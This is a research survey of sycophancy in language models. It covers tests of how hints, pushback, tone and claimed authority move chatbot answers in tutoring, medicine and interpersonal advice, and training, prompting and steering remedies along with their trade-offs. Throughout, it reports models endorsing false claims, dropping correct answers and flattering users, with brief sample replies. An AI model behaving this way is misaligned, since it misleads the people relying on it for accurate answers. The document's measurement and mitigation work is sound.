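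Newer models resisted the confident tag. In the first form of the question, Claude 3 Haiku agreed 7 points more often when the user added "right?", while the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often. OpenAI's models moved from +4 to −28 over their successive releases. This looks like progress until the user states the same preference without a tag. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, and it did so in 105 of the 106 models, including those that resisted "right?" most. Parikh concludes that the models respond to the form of the request, and points out that if developers trained against leading questions of roughly this kind, a test built on them would show a cure that the models don't have. (Earlier work had found more sycophancy towards statements than towards questions, so an interface might reword one as the other.)

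The table also shows how much a sycophancy score depends on its baseline. Averaged over the models, "right?" lowered agreement by 7.1 points in the first form, 1.4 in the second and 17 in the third. The same models therefore look either balanced or strongly resistant to pressure, depending on which neutral question the researcher uses as the baseline. The forced one-word reply is also ambiguous, because a "no" may mean that the model prefers the other name or that it declines to choose.

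### Pushback after the answer

In a pushback test, the model answers first, the user then objects, and the researcher records whether the answer changes. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) examined how much of the change happens because the objection comes from a user. They collected questions on which two models had disagreed and gave one model the other's full reasoning, either as a user's follow-up message or side by side with its own answer for an impartial comparison.

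Seven of the eight models accepted the opposing argument more often when it came from the user, while GPT-4o mini accepted it less often. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B accepted the user's argument 86.0% of the time, against 56.5% in the comparison, and GPT-4.1 did so 36.2% of the time, against 26.5%. The argument was identical in both cases, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

Tone had an even larger effect. Formally worded messages persuaded the models 24.1% of the time on average when they contained only the rival answer, and 56.1% of the time when they also contained the full reasoning. The blunt remark "The answer should be C", with no reasoning, succeeded 84.5% of the time. The formal messages included a request that the model assess the suggestion and consider its own earlier analysis, but the blunt remark did not, so the models may have treated it as an instruction.

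Confidence probably has no single effect that holds across scripts. In the tag-question study, models agreed more with a tentative user than with a confident one, which seems to contradict the result above. But the tags came before the model had given an answer and concerned matters of taste, and many of the models in that study are newer. "The answer should be C" is also a plain assertion without a tag, and Parikh found plain assertions hard for nearly all models to resist.

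### Tutors under pressure

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a test built around three ways students put pressure on a tutor. It starts from 360 misconceptions in mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each conversation, the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student applies pressure, and the tutor replies again. The student may defend the mistake with advanced jargon that doesn't apply (such as relativity in an introductory mechanics problem), appeal to an authority such as class notes, or beg the tutor not to say they are wrong. Each kind of pressure comes at three levels of confidence, which makes nine versions of every misconception and 3,240 items in all.

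The test covered two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 2,268 items kept for the final test, both endorsed or blurred the misconception about 14% of the time, but under different pressures:

| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea to save face | 18.1% | 8.9% |

A single overall score would have made the two tutors look alike. To fix them, a developer would need to teach GPT-5.2 to comfort students without conceding the point, and Claude to keep to the level of the course. Neither tutor was reliably more likely to give in when the student was more confident. Claude's worst result, 27%, came when a hesitant student used misplaced jargon.

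The rates depend heavily on who marks the replies. The two models also served as judges, and Claude marked 634 replies as sycophantic while GPT-5.2 marked only 120. GPT-5.2 did not flag any of its own replies, but it also missed nearly all of Claude's failures, so favouritism was not the main reason. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 disagreements and decided that 520 were sycophantic. They also checked a sample of replies on which the judges had agreed, and changed 10 of 98 passes to failures. If the same share of all the agreed passes were failures, the overall rate would be about 23% rather than 14%, although a sample of 98 leaves a wide margin. The researchers who made these decisions had also designed the test.

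In most tests of this kind, the user who objects is wrong, but in one small chemistry test the objection was usually right. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT six sets of a student's results from making adipic acid, a standard laboratory exercise. One set was sound, and the other five each contained a planted error. After ChatGPT's first evaluation, the user asked whether it was sure and said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong with the results, without saying what. In the third message, the user asked for a line-by-line check.

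ChatGPT found three of the five errors at first and all five after pushback in the second message. The pushback also led it to raise speculative concerns about the sound results, though it kept its correct calculation. All six replies to the second message began by granting that the teaching assistant might be right or had reason to question the results.

One case shows that a model can find an error without fixing it. The planted mistake was 2.75 litres of a starting material instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT at first accepted the litres, rearranged the calculation around them, and reported a yield of 51.2%. When challenged, it recognised the unit error but kept the 51.2%, although the correct figure was about 55.5%. The test consisted of six conversations, each run once in July 2026, so it cannot show how often such failures occur. The second message in every conversation combined a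 teaching assistant's authority with an instruction to look again, so the test also cannot separate their effects.

### Medical questions

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, combined hints and pushback in one experiment. They took 500 consumer health questions with verified answers and wrote one false claim for each, which a physician checked. The user made the claim either with the question or after the model had answered correctly. The user was a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson, and cited no evidence, one invented article or a set of invented guidelines. In half of the trials, the model also had the verified answer in its instructions. They ran every combination ten times on each of five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), for a total of 1.2 million trials.

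Models adopted the false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came with the question and in 6.99% when it came as pushback. SycEval had used the same source of questions and found the higher rate when the claim came with the question. But Ping and colleagues' two rates are hard to compare because they were scored differently. When the claim came with the question, the study counted only wrong answers that matched it. For pushback, it counted reversals among answers that had been right. These different starting points can produce different rates even if a model is equally easy to sway in both cases.

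Invented guidelines raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% when they came with the question, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when they came as pushback. Two of the models write out their reasoning before answering, and they spent more of it examining the user's evidence when that evidence arrived as a challenge. This plausibly explains the lower rate, since a model that has already dealt with the medical question can concentrate on the citation. The pattern did not hold for every model. One invented article made Qwen2.5-72B more likely to give way under pushback.

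When a model used more than 40% of the sentences in its written reasoning to re-examine its earlier answer, it gave in about 77% of the time. The re-examination may not have caused this, since a model that is about to change its answer is likely to discuss the old one anyway.

Under pushback, a claim from a self-described physician had 2.62 times the odds of succeeding that a layperson's claim had. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Putting the verified answer in a model's instructions helped, but the success rate of claims under pushback was still 6.3%.

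Sycophancy under pushback depended more on the question than on the model. A question one standard deviation harder than average to answer without giving way had 16 times the odds of producing sycophancy, while a model one standard deviation more pliable than average had 5.6 times the odds. If an average model gives way 1% of the time on an average question, it would give way about 14% of the time on the harder question, and the more pliable model would give way about 5% of the time on the average one. Questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk produced the most sycophancy, at 16.6%, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% for other types. A test with many such questions would make any model look worse, so two medical tests can give different results for the same model without either being faulty.

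GPT-OSS-120B graded all the trials and was also one of the five models tested. It had by far the lowest rate under pushback, at 0.41%. Its grades agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 480 (0.866, where 1 is perfect). The EduFrameTrap results, however, are a reason for some suspicion of a low rate when a model grades itself.

### Both sides of one conflict

Questions about a quarrel between flatmates have no answer key, so a test that adds a hint or a wrong suggestion is of little use. For three of its four behaviours (validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing), ELEPHANT instead compares chatbots with people. A judge model labels whether each reply shows the behaviour, and the score is the chatbot's rate minus the rate among people who answered the same questions. If a chatbot validated the user in 80% of replies and people did so in 30%, the score would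 be 50 points. Across 11 models, Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots protected the user's face about 45 percentage points more than people did. Strangers on a forum that exists to pass judgement are probably blunter than a friend or a counsellor would be, so part of this gap may come from using them as the comparison.

The measure for moral conflicts needs no human comparison. The program describes a quarrel to a model in the first person from one side and asks whether the narrator did wrong, then does the same from the other side in a separate conversation. For example, one flatmate says they threw out the other's food because it had gone off, and the other says it was still good. A model may side with either of them or blame both, but Cheng and colleagues found that models told both narrators they had done nothing wrong in 48% of cases.

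This design detects inconsistency without anyone having to decide who was right, which makes it the best available check on moral advice. It can still mislead if the two accounts differ in substance. Real people leave out what embarrasses them, and a model that is told only that the food had spoiled may reasonably excuse the person who threw it away. The design also fails to detect a model that gives the same bad verdict on both accounts.

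### A simulated user who adapts

All these scripts fix the user's words in advance, or nearly do. In FIGS, which Pulipaka and colleagues released in September 2026, another language model instead plays the user and reacts to what the assistant says. This model follows a plan that includes a personal history, a writing style and a list of arguments it can use. FIGS has 500 scenarios, ranging from health and money to family life, and each conversation has five user messages and five replies.

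In one example, the user is a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. If the user says only "I need you to take my side", the assistant should keep saying that nobody has shown intent. If the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits sabotaging the deadline, the assistant should change its view. FIGS has a rule for each case, along with five other rules on sycophancy, such as keeping praise proportionate and stating an unwelcome conclusion clearly. Under three separate rules on warmth, the assistant should acknowledge what the user has shared, describe it accurately and leave the user's decisions to the user.

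A judge model reads the whole conversation and gives two scores from 1 to 4, where 1 is a pass and anything higher is a failure. To score sycophancy, it finds the sentence that most favours the user's preferred view and checks whether deleting it would change the recommendation. The failure is mild if the recommendation would stay the same and more serious if it would change. In the main results, 390 scenarios measure sycophancy and the other 110 measure warmth.

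With ordinary instructions, the eight models failed on sycophancy in 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of scenarios. Giving in to pressure was the most common fault. Failures of warmth were rare except in Grok, where the rate was 26.4%. Pulipaka and colleagues then changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. A factual prompt told the models to put accuracy first. A calibrated prompt kept those rules and added instructions to show proportionate warmth and pay attention to what the user had disclosed.

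| Model | System prompt | Sycophancy failures | Warmth failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| | Factual | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| | Calibrated | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| | Factual | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| | Calibrated | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The factual prompt nearly eliminated sycophancy in both models, but it made Gemini fail to respond properly to the person in two in five warmth scenarios. Judged by sycophancy score alone, this would have been a clear success. The calibrated prompt reduced sycophancy less but avoided the coldness. It had a similar effect on the other two models that received it, GLM 5.3 (from 55.1% to 28.2%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (from 42.3% to 18.7%).

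The researchers tuned the calibrated prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so the results show that a prompt can satisfy both sets of rules, but this one may not work as well elsewhere. Some of the difficulty is in the wording, since two of four assistants still became colder with a different accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth.

The failure rates don't estimate everyday behaviour either. The researchers drafted every scenario twice, and where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one version, they kept that one. This made the test harder than choosing at random would have, perhaps especially for DeepSeek, which is one of the eight models tested. They also cite the fact that 94% of failures came after the first reply as evidence that sycophancy builds up during a conversation. But four of the five replies come after the first, so 80% of failures would fall there even if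 they were spread evenly. The build-up looks real, but smaller than the 94% figure implies.

### When a changed answer is no failure

Pushback tests count changed answers, but a change can be justified. Pulipaka and colleagues reran SycEval, which counts any change between right and wrong as sycophancy, on 400 questions with a current model, GPT-5.6 Luna. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the grader, SycEval's method flagged 40 replies to the strongest rebuttal. The FIGS judge also flagged 20 of these. The researchers read the other 20 and found that the model had corrected a wrong answer in nine and kept its right answer in eleven, which the grader had misclassified. With the older GPT-4o as the grader, the method flagged 93 of the same replies. SYCON Bench has a similar weakness. Its method recorded a change of side in 25 of 55 FIGS scenarios in which the user supplies good new evidence.

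A model may also give way because it was guessing. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this before applying any pressure. They put each ten-option question to a model 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4) and calculated the entropy of its answers:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of runs in which the model chose option $a$. $H$ is 0 if the model chooses the same option every time, 1 if it splits evenly between two options, and 2 if it splits evenly between four. The researchers then gave the model a shorter version of the question with four options. After it chose one, they offered a fifth option that was always wrong and recorded whether it switched.

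Models switched answers more often when they were uncertain. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7% of the time when its answers had been unanimous and 77% of the time otherwise. Across seven models, the average rates were 10.1% and 37.6% on economics, and 29.0% and 39.6% on medical diagnosis. Guo and colleagues count only switching from unanimous answers ($H = 0$) as pure sycophancy and say that existing tests overestimate it.

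Uncertain questions raise the measured rate at which models give way, but on average not by much. Leaving them all out lowers the overall rate from 12.6% to 10.1% on economics and from 31.3% to 29.0% on diagnosis. Uncertainty explains a good deal about which questions a model gives way on, but most of the measured rate remains when those questions are excluded. The effect is larger for some models, such as GPT-5.4, whose rate on business questions falls from 20.4% to 13.9%.

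"Pure" also overstates what remains. The message in the main test said only that there was an alternative option to consider and told the model to re-evaluate the question, which is closer to a request to think again than to a user's opinion. Unanimous models also switched more often when the new option was more plausible, which a simple tendency to please would not explain.

This fits Shapira and colleagues' argument that factual sycophancy is one part of in-context updating, the general process by which a model revises its answer in response to new information in the conversation. The models they tested gave more weight to sources with more accurate stated records, and usually followed a trustworthy source when it contradicted the user. However, an unsupported claim had more effect on their answers when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

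Making models defer less to users also tends to make them less willing to accept suggestions from reliable sources. When Shapira and colleagues used prompts that warned models only about deferring to the user, the models adopted fewer suggestions from both the user and reliable sources. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models, where 1 would be perfect).

They also examined two small open-weight models. They identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, and performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. But the models also became less likely to accept corrections from experts and reference works when their first answer had been wrong. When the researchers searched separately for the weights that contributed to updating from reliable sources, they found about a third of the same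 1,000. Repeating the search for sycophancy weights with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so the two mechanisms are only partly shared. The researchers found no consistent sign that the same weights contributed to flattery or moral validation.

FIGS gives a more encouraging result. In its scenarios where the user brings good evidence, no model failed by refusing to update, even with the factual prompt. The two findings can both be true, because a documented admission in a long conversation is much better evidence than a line saying that an expert prefers option B. An agreeable model would also pass this test easily, since the evidence favours the user. But the factual prompt had made the models much less agreeable and they still accepted the evidence, which makes the result more informative.

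### What scripted users cannot reveal

A script sets how often the user is right, which largely determines whether giving way does harm. Kim and Khashabi arranged for the models' first answers to be right about half the time, and whenever a first answer was wrong, the challenge contained the correct one. Models accepted the blunt "The answer should be C" in 92.9% of the cases where they had been wrong and 75.7% of those where they had been right. At these rates, accuracy rises by about 9 points when half the first answers are right. If 90% had been right and users had challenged every answer, accuracy would have fallen to about 31%. Accuracy would stay the same if about 45% of the challenged answers were wrong. Real users don't choose at random which answers to challenge, and scripted tests can't measure how well they choose.

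In a scripted test, the replies also have no consequences for a real person. A simulated user leaves or presses harder after a dismissive reply only if its designers planned for it. The choice of simulator also affects the results. In FIGS, a more capable simulated user exposed more failures of warmth, while sycophancy rates stayed about the same. Real users may also get different replies because of their earlier chats.

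The student in EduFrameTrap is imaginary, so the test cannot measure whether a tutor's answers change what a student believes. It records a failure when the tutor says that mistaken class notes are right, but a real student might have noticed the tutor's hedging, checked the textbook or forgotten the exchange by the next lesson. Kasneci and Kasneci treat their figures as a warning to consider before a tutor is used in a classroom, and they leave it to studies with learners to establish whether the false beliefs last.

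## Training experiments that raise or lower agreement

A scripted test can show how sycophantic a finished model is, but not which part of its training made it so. To find the cause, researchers train copies of one model in different ways, or compare copies saved at different stages of training, and give them all the same test. They evaluate remedies the same way.

### What human feedback rewards

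Much later work builds on the analysis of human feedback in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the human raters' choice when the others were equal. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness helped too. This effect size is consistent with the small gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found in the same data.

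A preference in the data does not necessarily affect the chatbot's behaviour, so Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy while optimising answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2. They first used it to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from an earlier Claude model. With more drafts to choose from, the chosen answers were less swayed by a user's guess and less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes, and its feedback on arguments leaned further towards the user's opinion of them. The model already showed some sycophancy when this stage began.

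The same reward model therefore reduced one behaviour in one setting and increased it in another, which the formal model of RLHF allows for.

The reward model also gave curt corrections low scores. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote three kinds of reply: a bare "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", a correction that explained the mistake, and a persuasive endorsement of the misconception. The reward model scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements were more persuasive than ordinary flattery because each was the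 highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts.

The reward model selected less sycophantic drafts when the researchers placed a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation it scored.

### Agreement at each stage of training

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 saved versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions ranged from base models, trained only to predict text, to the released chatbots. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". In a separate test, the user objected after the model answered.

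The researchers separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far a claim moved it. They defined a model's lead as

$$\text{lead} = \log\frac{p(\text{own answer})}{p(\text{suggested answer})}$$

and the push as the amount by which the claim reduced the lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of 1.1. A push of 1.5 changes its answer. If later training raises these figures to 96% and 2%, the lead is 3.9 and the same push changes nothing. The trained model would look less sycophantic in an ordinary test, although the claim had moved it just as far.

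Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source. Later training made the models firmer and changed how much each source's claim affected them. Base models mostly kept their answers when the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but later training made every model abandon correct answers more often, however firmly it held them. If the objection named another option, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones.

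Better preference data might therefore make chatbots less likely to change their answers when users object, but leave much of their tendency to defer to claims in the question. The finding about base models is less certain. Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which small base models gave up their answers about half the time. Results may depend on how a test presents a conversation to a model that hasn't been trained to converse. A base model may also keep its answer simply because consistent text is more common than text that contradicts itself.

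### Training for kindness

Rewards can also come from an AI judge that scores answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether criteria about kindness could encourage sycophancy. They looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, against criteria that emphasised or suppressed such a value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the emphasising criteria. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

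This effect is modest and was found in one model, using values selected to produce it. In the same study, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, without training.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found larger effects from training on tone. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while preserving their content. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

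The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals, whose error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract reports a larger rise of 10 to 30 points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. It grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, and to 11.9 when they said they were sad. In the paper's illustration, the warm model responds to a user who feels down and thinks the earth is flat with sympathy and "You're right", while the original responds that the earth is a sphere.

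The warm models made more mistakes than the original models even when the user had expressed no opinion, so much of the increase in errors was not sycophancy. The gap was 6.8 points on questions with no stated belief or emotion, and 12.1 points on questions with both a false belief and an emotion. Roughly half of the larger gap therefore depended on the belief and emotion the user had expressed.

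Several checks make it unlikely that the training simply damaged the models. Four of the five did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge, and all five did on mathematics. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but the gap in error rates was still 7 points after adjusting for length. In the most telling check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

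The study does not show that every kind of warmth reduces accuracy. The researchers intended its training material to be more validating, as well as more empathetic and informal, so some of the extra agreement may come from how they defined warmth. Asking for warmth in the system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects than training. FIGS's calibrated prompt reduced sycophancy while keeping replies warm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but have not tested this.

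### Teaching a model to stand firm

In an early remedy for sycophancy, proposed in 2023, Wei and colleagues trained models on synthetic examples in which a user's opinion has no bearing on the truth. A program can generate thousands of messages in which someone states a view about a claim, and pair each with an answer that depends only on the claim. If the user is right in half the examples, neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the user helps the model find the answer, but if the user is always wrong, the model may learn to contradict people.

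Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common alternative that uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It needs no separate reward model. Training increases the margin

$$M = \log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_l)}$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $p$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and $p_{\text{start}}$ is the probability it gave before training. The margin grows when the preferred answer becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely. To reduce sycophancy, developers can prefer the answer that stays correct under pressure and reject the one that gives way.

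Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, checked whether training models to resist pressure also makes them worse at changing their answers when the evidence warrants it. They tested four small open models on four sets of questions. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. The table shows, in percentage points, how DPO changed the behaviour of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on new questions from each set. One version was trained only to resist pressure, and the other was also trained to accept evidence.

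| Questions | Resist only: gives way | Resist only: accepts evidence | Both: gives way | Both: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

The fact-checking result is the clearest case of over-correction. Before training, the model accepted good evidence about 80% of the time. Training cut that rate by 53.7 points, so the model then rejected most good evidence.

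Learning to resist pressure did not always cause over-correction. On lesser-known facts, it also made the model better at accepting evidence. Training on both goals avoided the large losses in this model, although the model gave way more often on mathematics than before. The paper reports a trade-off for the resist-only version on three of the four question sets, but some of these trade-offs were small. On common misconceptions, the only decline was 3 points, when the user presented the note as their own view.

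Results for the other models varied. Before training, Qwen3 8B gave way the least often, only 17% of the time, but training it to resist pressure made it give way more often on all four sets. Ma and colleagues also tried supervised training on the preferred answers alone, as Wei and colleagues had, and found similar trade-offs. Every conversation had only two turns and the supplied evidence always supported the correct answer, so the study can't show whether the models became too ready to accept bad evidence or would give way later in a longer conversation.

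### Tuning part of the network

If a small part of a network produces most of the sycophancy, training only that part might leave other abilities intact. Chen and colleagues introduced pinpoint tuning in 2024 based on this idea. They looked for the attention heads that contributed most to sycophancy and trained only those. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text.

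The method can be selective only if the chosen components do little else. Ma and colleagues ranked components by how much they contributed to giving way under pressure, then by how much they contributed to accepting evidence. On questions about common misconceptions, the two lists of the top 50 attention heads had 26 to 35 heads in common, depending on the model. The lists of the top 50 neurons in the layers between attention steps had 32 to 45 in common.

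These overlaps are much larger than the one-third Shapira and colleagues found when they compared individual weights. One possible reason is that Ma and colleagues compared each kind of follow-up message with no follow-up at all. A component that responds to any second message would appear on both lists, whether or not it helps distinguish pressure from evidence. The overlap is a good reason to test whether targeted tuning makes a model less able to update on evidence, but it does not show that resisting pressure and updating on evidence are inseparable.

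### A case from autism therapy

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, applied preference training to a type of autism therapy in which unearned praise can undermine the treatment. The therapist gives the child an instruction, rewards a correct response, and avoids praising an incorrect one. A chatbot might instead praise a wrong answer or follow the child to another topic.

Suppose the child says that a banana is blue. A sycophantic reply might be "Yes, well done! What colour is the banana?", and a better one would be "Look again. What colour is the banana?" Only the opening needs to change, but ordinary DPO makes the entire rejected reply less likely, including the question, which was fine. Lai and colleagues worked on both the examples and the training rule to avoid this.

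They began with real therapy conversations and had a language model write mistaken or evasive responses from the child. A chatbot they trained on therapy dialogue then answered. If its reply was sycophantic, GPT-4.1 corrected it with as few edits as possible, and if the reply was sound, GPT-4.1 wrote a sycophantic version. A specialist removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

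Their training rule, TD-DPO, replaces the log-probability of the rejected reply with a weighted sum over its tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes:

$$\log p_{\text{weighted}}(y_l) = \sum_t w_t \log p(y_{l,t})$$

Here $y_{l,t}$ is the token at position $t$, whose probability depends on the text before it. The best setting in their tests gave a weight of 2 to tokens that differ from the preferred reply and 0.5 to tokens the two replies share. Training therefore acts mainly on "Yes, well done!" and much less on the question about the banana.

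A human expert judged 30–35% of replies from the three original models to be free of sycophancy. Ordinary training on therapy dialogue raised this to 57–65%, DPO to 80–88%, and TD-DPO to 89–93%. TD-DPO's advantage over DPO was smallest for Qwen2.5 7B, with nine more sycophancy-free replies out of 182. For that model, TD-DPO mainly improved the quality of the language. DPO had increased its repeated four-word sequences from 1.0% to 4.1%, partly because the model had become less likely to end its reply at the right place. With TD-DPO, the figure was 0.3%.

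The child is wrong or evasive in all 182 test items, so a chatbot that never praised anyone could score well, even though praise for correct answers is essential to the therapy. Lai and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that TD-DPO avoids this problem. On ordinary therapy conversations, its replies remained almost as similar to the therapists' as they had been before preference training.

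They also tested the method on another dataset, in which a model should accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. TD-DPO reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for DPO. However, they trained the models on 90% of that dataset and tested them on the rest, so the method worked on a new task, but the behaviour learned from the first dataset may not carry over to it.

Unlike most studies of remedies, this one included long conversations. GPT-4o played an autistic child in 50 conversations of 20 turns, and three clinicians rated the transcripts. The TD-DPO model scored highest overall among the models and came closest to real therapists in following the therapy's principles, with 3.27 out of 4. No real children took part, and a simulated child may be easier to bring back to the task.

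### Steering the network while it runs

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged and alters its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. Researchers average the activations over replies that show a behaviour and subtract the average over replies that do not. The result is a direction, $w$, which they add to the activations $h$ while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

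A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* uses this method to test whether agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user share a mechanism. It uses simple examples, such as a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and varies whether the claim is true and whether the reply includes praise. It then compares the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

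In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost the same, with a similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout. Steering along the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering along the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

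If this separation holds in practice, developers could reduce false agreement without making a tutor reject correct answers. They would also need to address flattery separately, because a model that stopped endorsing mistakes might still praise the people who made them.

The main experiments show the separation by increasing false agreement and praise, not by reducing them. The researchers chose questions that the models could answer, so false agreement started near zero and could hardly fall. The direction for false agreement may also partly represent the falsity of the answer instead of a tendency to please. In SYCON Bench's longer conversations, steering towards sycophancy made the model give way about a quarter of a turn earlier, while steering with the direction for true agreement had almost no effect. This supports the separation outside short arithmetic problems, but again by making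 the model more sycophantic.

Ma and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Their directions for yielding to pressure and for accepting evidence had similarities between 0.40 and 0.84. But they studied how models change their answers after a second message, not whether they agree with a claim in the first, and both directions include any effect of simply receiving a second message. When they removed the part the two directions share, the number of steering settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. They tested this only on questions about common misconceptions, and most settings still failed.

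Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, steered smaller units, the features found by a sparse autoencoder. This second network breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers had a language model rewrite replies in steps from strongly rejecting to strongly sycophantic, and kept the features whose activity rose steadily along the scale. Setting the sycophantic features to zero in Llama 3.1 8B gave an ELEPHANT score of 0.33, where lower means less sycophantic. The best anti-sycophancy prompt scored the same, and an older steering method scored 0.43.

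These scores come from 50 scenarios of one type. ELEPHANT also does not penalize withholding deserved support, so it cannot detect over-correction. In the paper's example of successful steering, the model answers "C" to a question whose only options are A and B. The features still detected sycophancy on new subjects, with at least 98% accuracy on questions about culture, office life and policy outside the United States. The researchers did not test steering on those subjects or in long conversations. For now, the features look more useful for monitoring a model than for correcting it.

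### Answering under the opposite assumption

A developer can also ask a model to consider what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. This needs no training or access to activations. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested the idea on debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter. They added a remark suggesting that the answer was yes or no, with varying certainty, and calculated

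$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user suggests yes})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{user suggests no})}$$

(They also add a tiny constant to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero.) If a model says yes to 80% of questions when the user suggests yes and to 40% when the user suggests no, $S$ is 0.3. A score of 0 means the suggestion makes no difference, and a negative score means the model tends to go against it.

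Telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. A prompt with ten worked examples was more effective. In the examples, the model identified the user's suggestion, considered what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, and consulted its general knowledge before deciding. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.6's score for the most certain remarks fell from 1.40 to 0.02, and most other models also came close to zero, but Gemma 3 4B remained at 0.37.

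The prompt over-corrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned slightly against users. Its average score moved from about −0.06 to about −0.23. A developer who applied the same prompt to every model would make Haiku 4.5 more contrary.

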